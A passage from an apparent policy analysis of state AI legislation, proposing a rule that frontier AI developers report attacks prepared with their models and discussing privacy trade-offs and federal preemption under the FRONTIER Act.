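The definition matters more because of the shutdown power, which, according to UA.News, the state could use where there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. If "catastrophic" kept its present meaning, officials who had seen 20 of the plotters' attacks and expected 20 more would struggle to justify an order, because none of the remaining attacks would be likely to cause more than 50 casualties. The related-incidents wording would not cover the attacks either, since the plotters have no common plan. To extend the power to such a series, a legislature would need to add a separate ground, such as "a continuing pattern of deaths or serious injuries".

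Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### A reporting rule for patterns

A bill could keep the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk and still require developers to report the attacks in a series to the state. It might say: "A frontier developer shall report any attack causing death or serious injury if it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that the attacker used one of its frontier models to prepare or carry out the attack. It may report unrelated attacks together every three months."

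A handful of quarterly reports would together list the plotters' 40 attacks. Three months would be far too slow for the bombing cell, whose campaign lasted three weeks, so the sample wording allows the delay only for unrelated attacks. The ordinary deadline would apply to the cell's bombings once the developer could link them. The drone run and the assembled plot would be reportable without anyone having to settle how many incidents there were or how much each model contributed. Because the rule doesn't use the list of conduct, it would also cover conventional bombs.

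The main drawback is the loss of privacy for users. A developer that had to find every such attack would need to search many innocent people's chats, so the sample wording applies only to facts the developer learns. But this limit would let a developer avoid reporting attacks by not looking for them. The bill could require developers to search a suspect's account when the police name the suspect. Such a search would affect few people, and the account is where useful evidence is most likely to be.

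Congress may decide whether a state can adopt such a rule. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by 29 November. The revised version would probably allow a state to require reports of small attacks, since that requirement would protect the public more than the federal bill does. The July version would likely have barred it as a new obligation.
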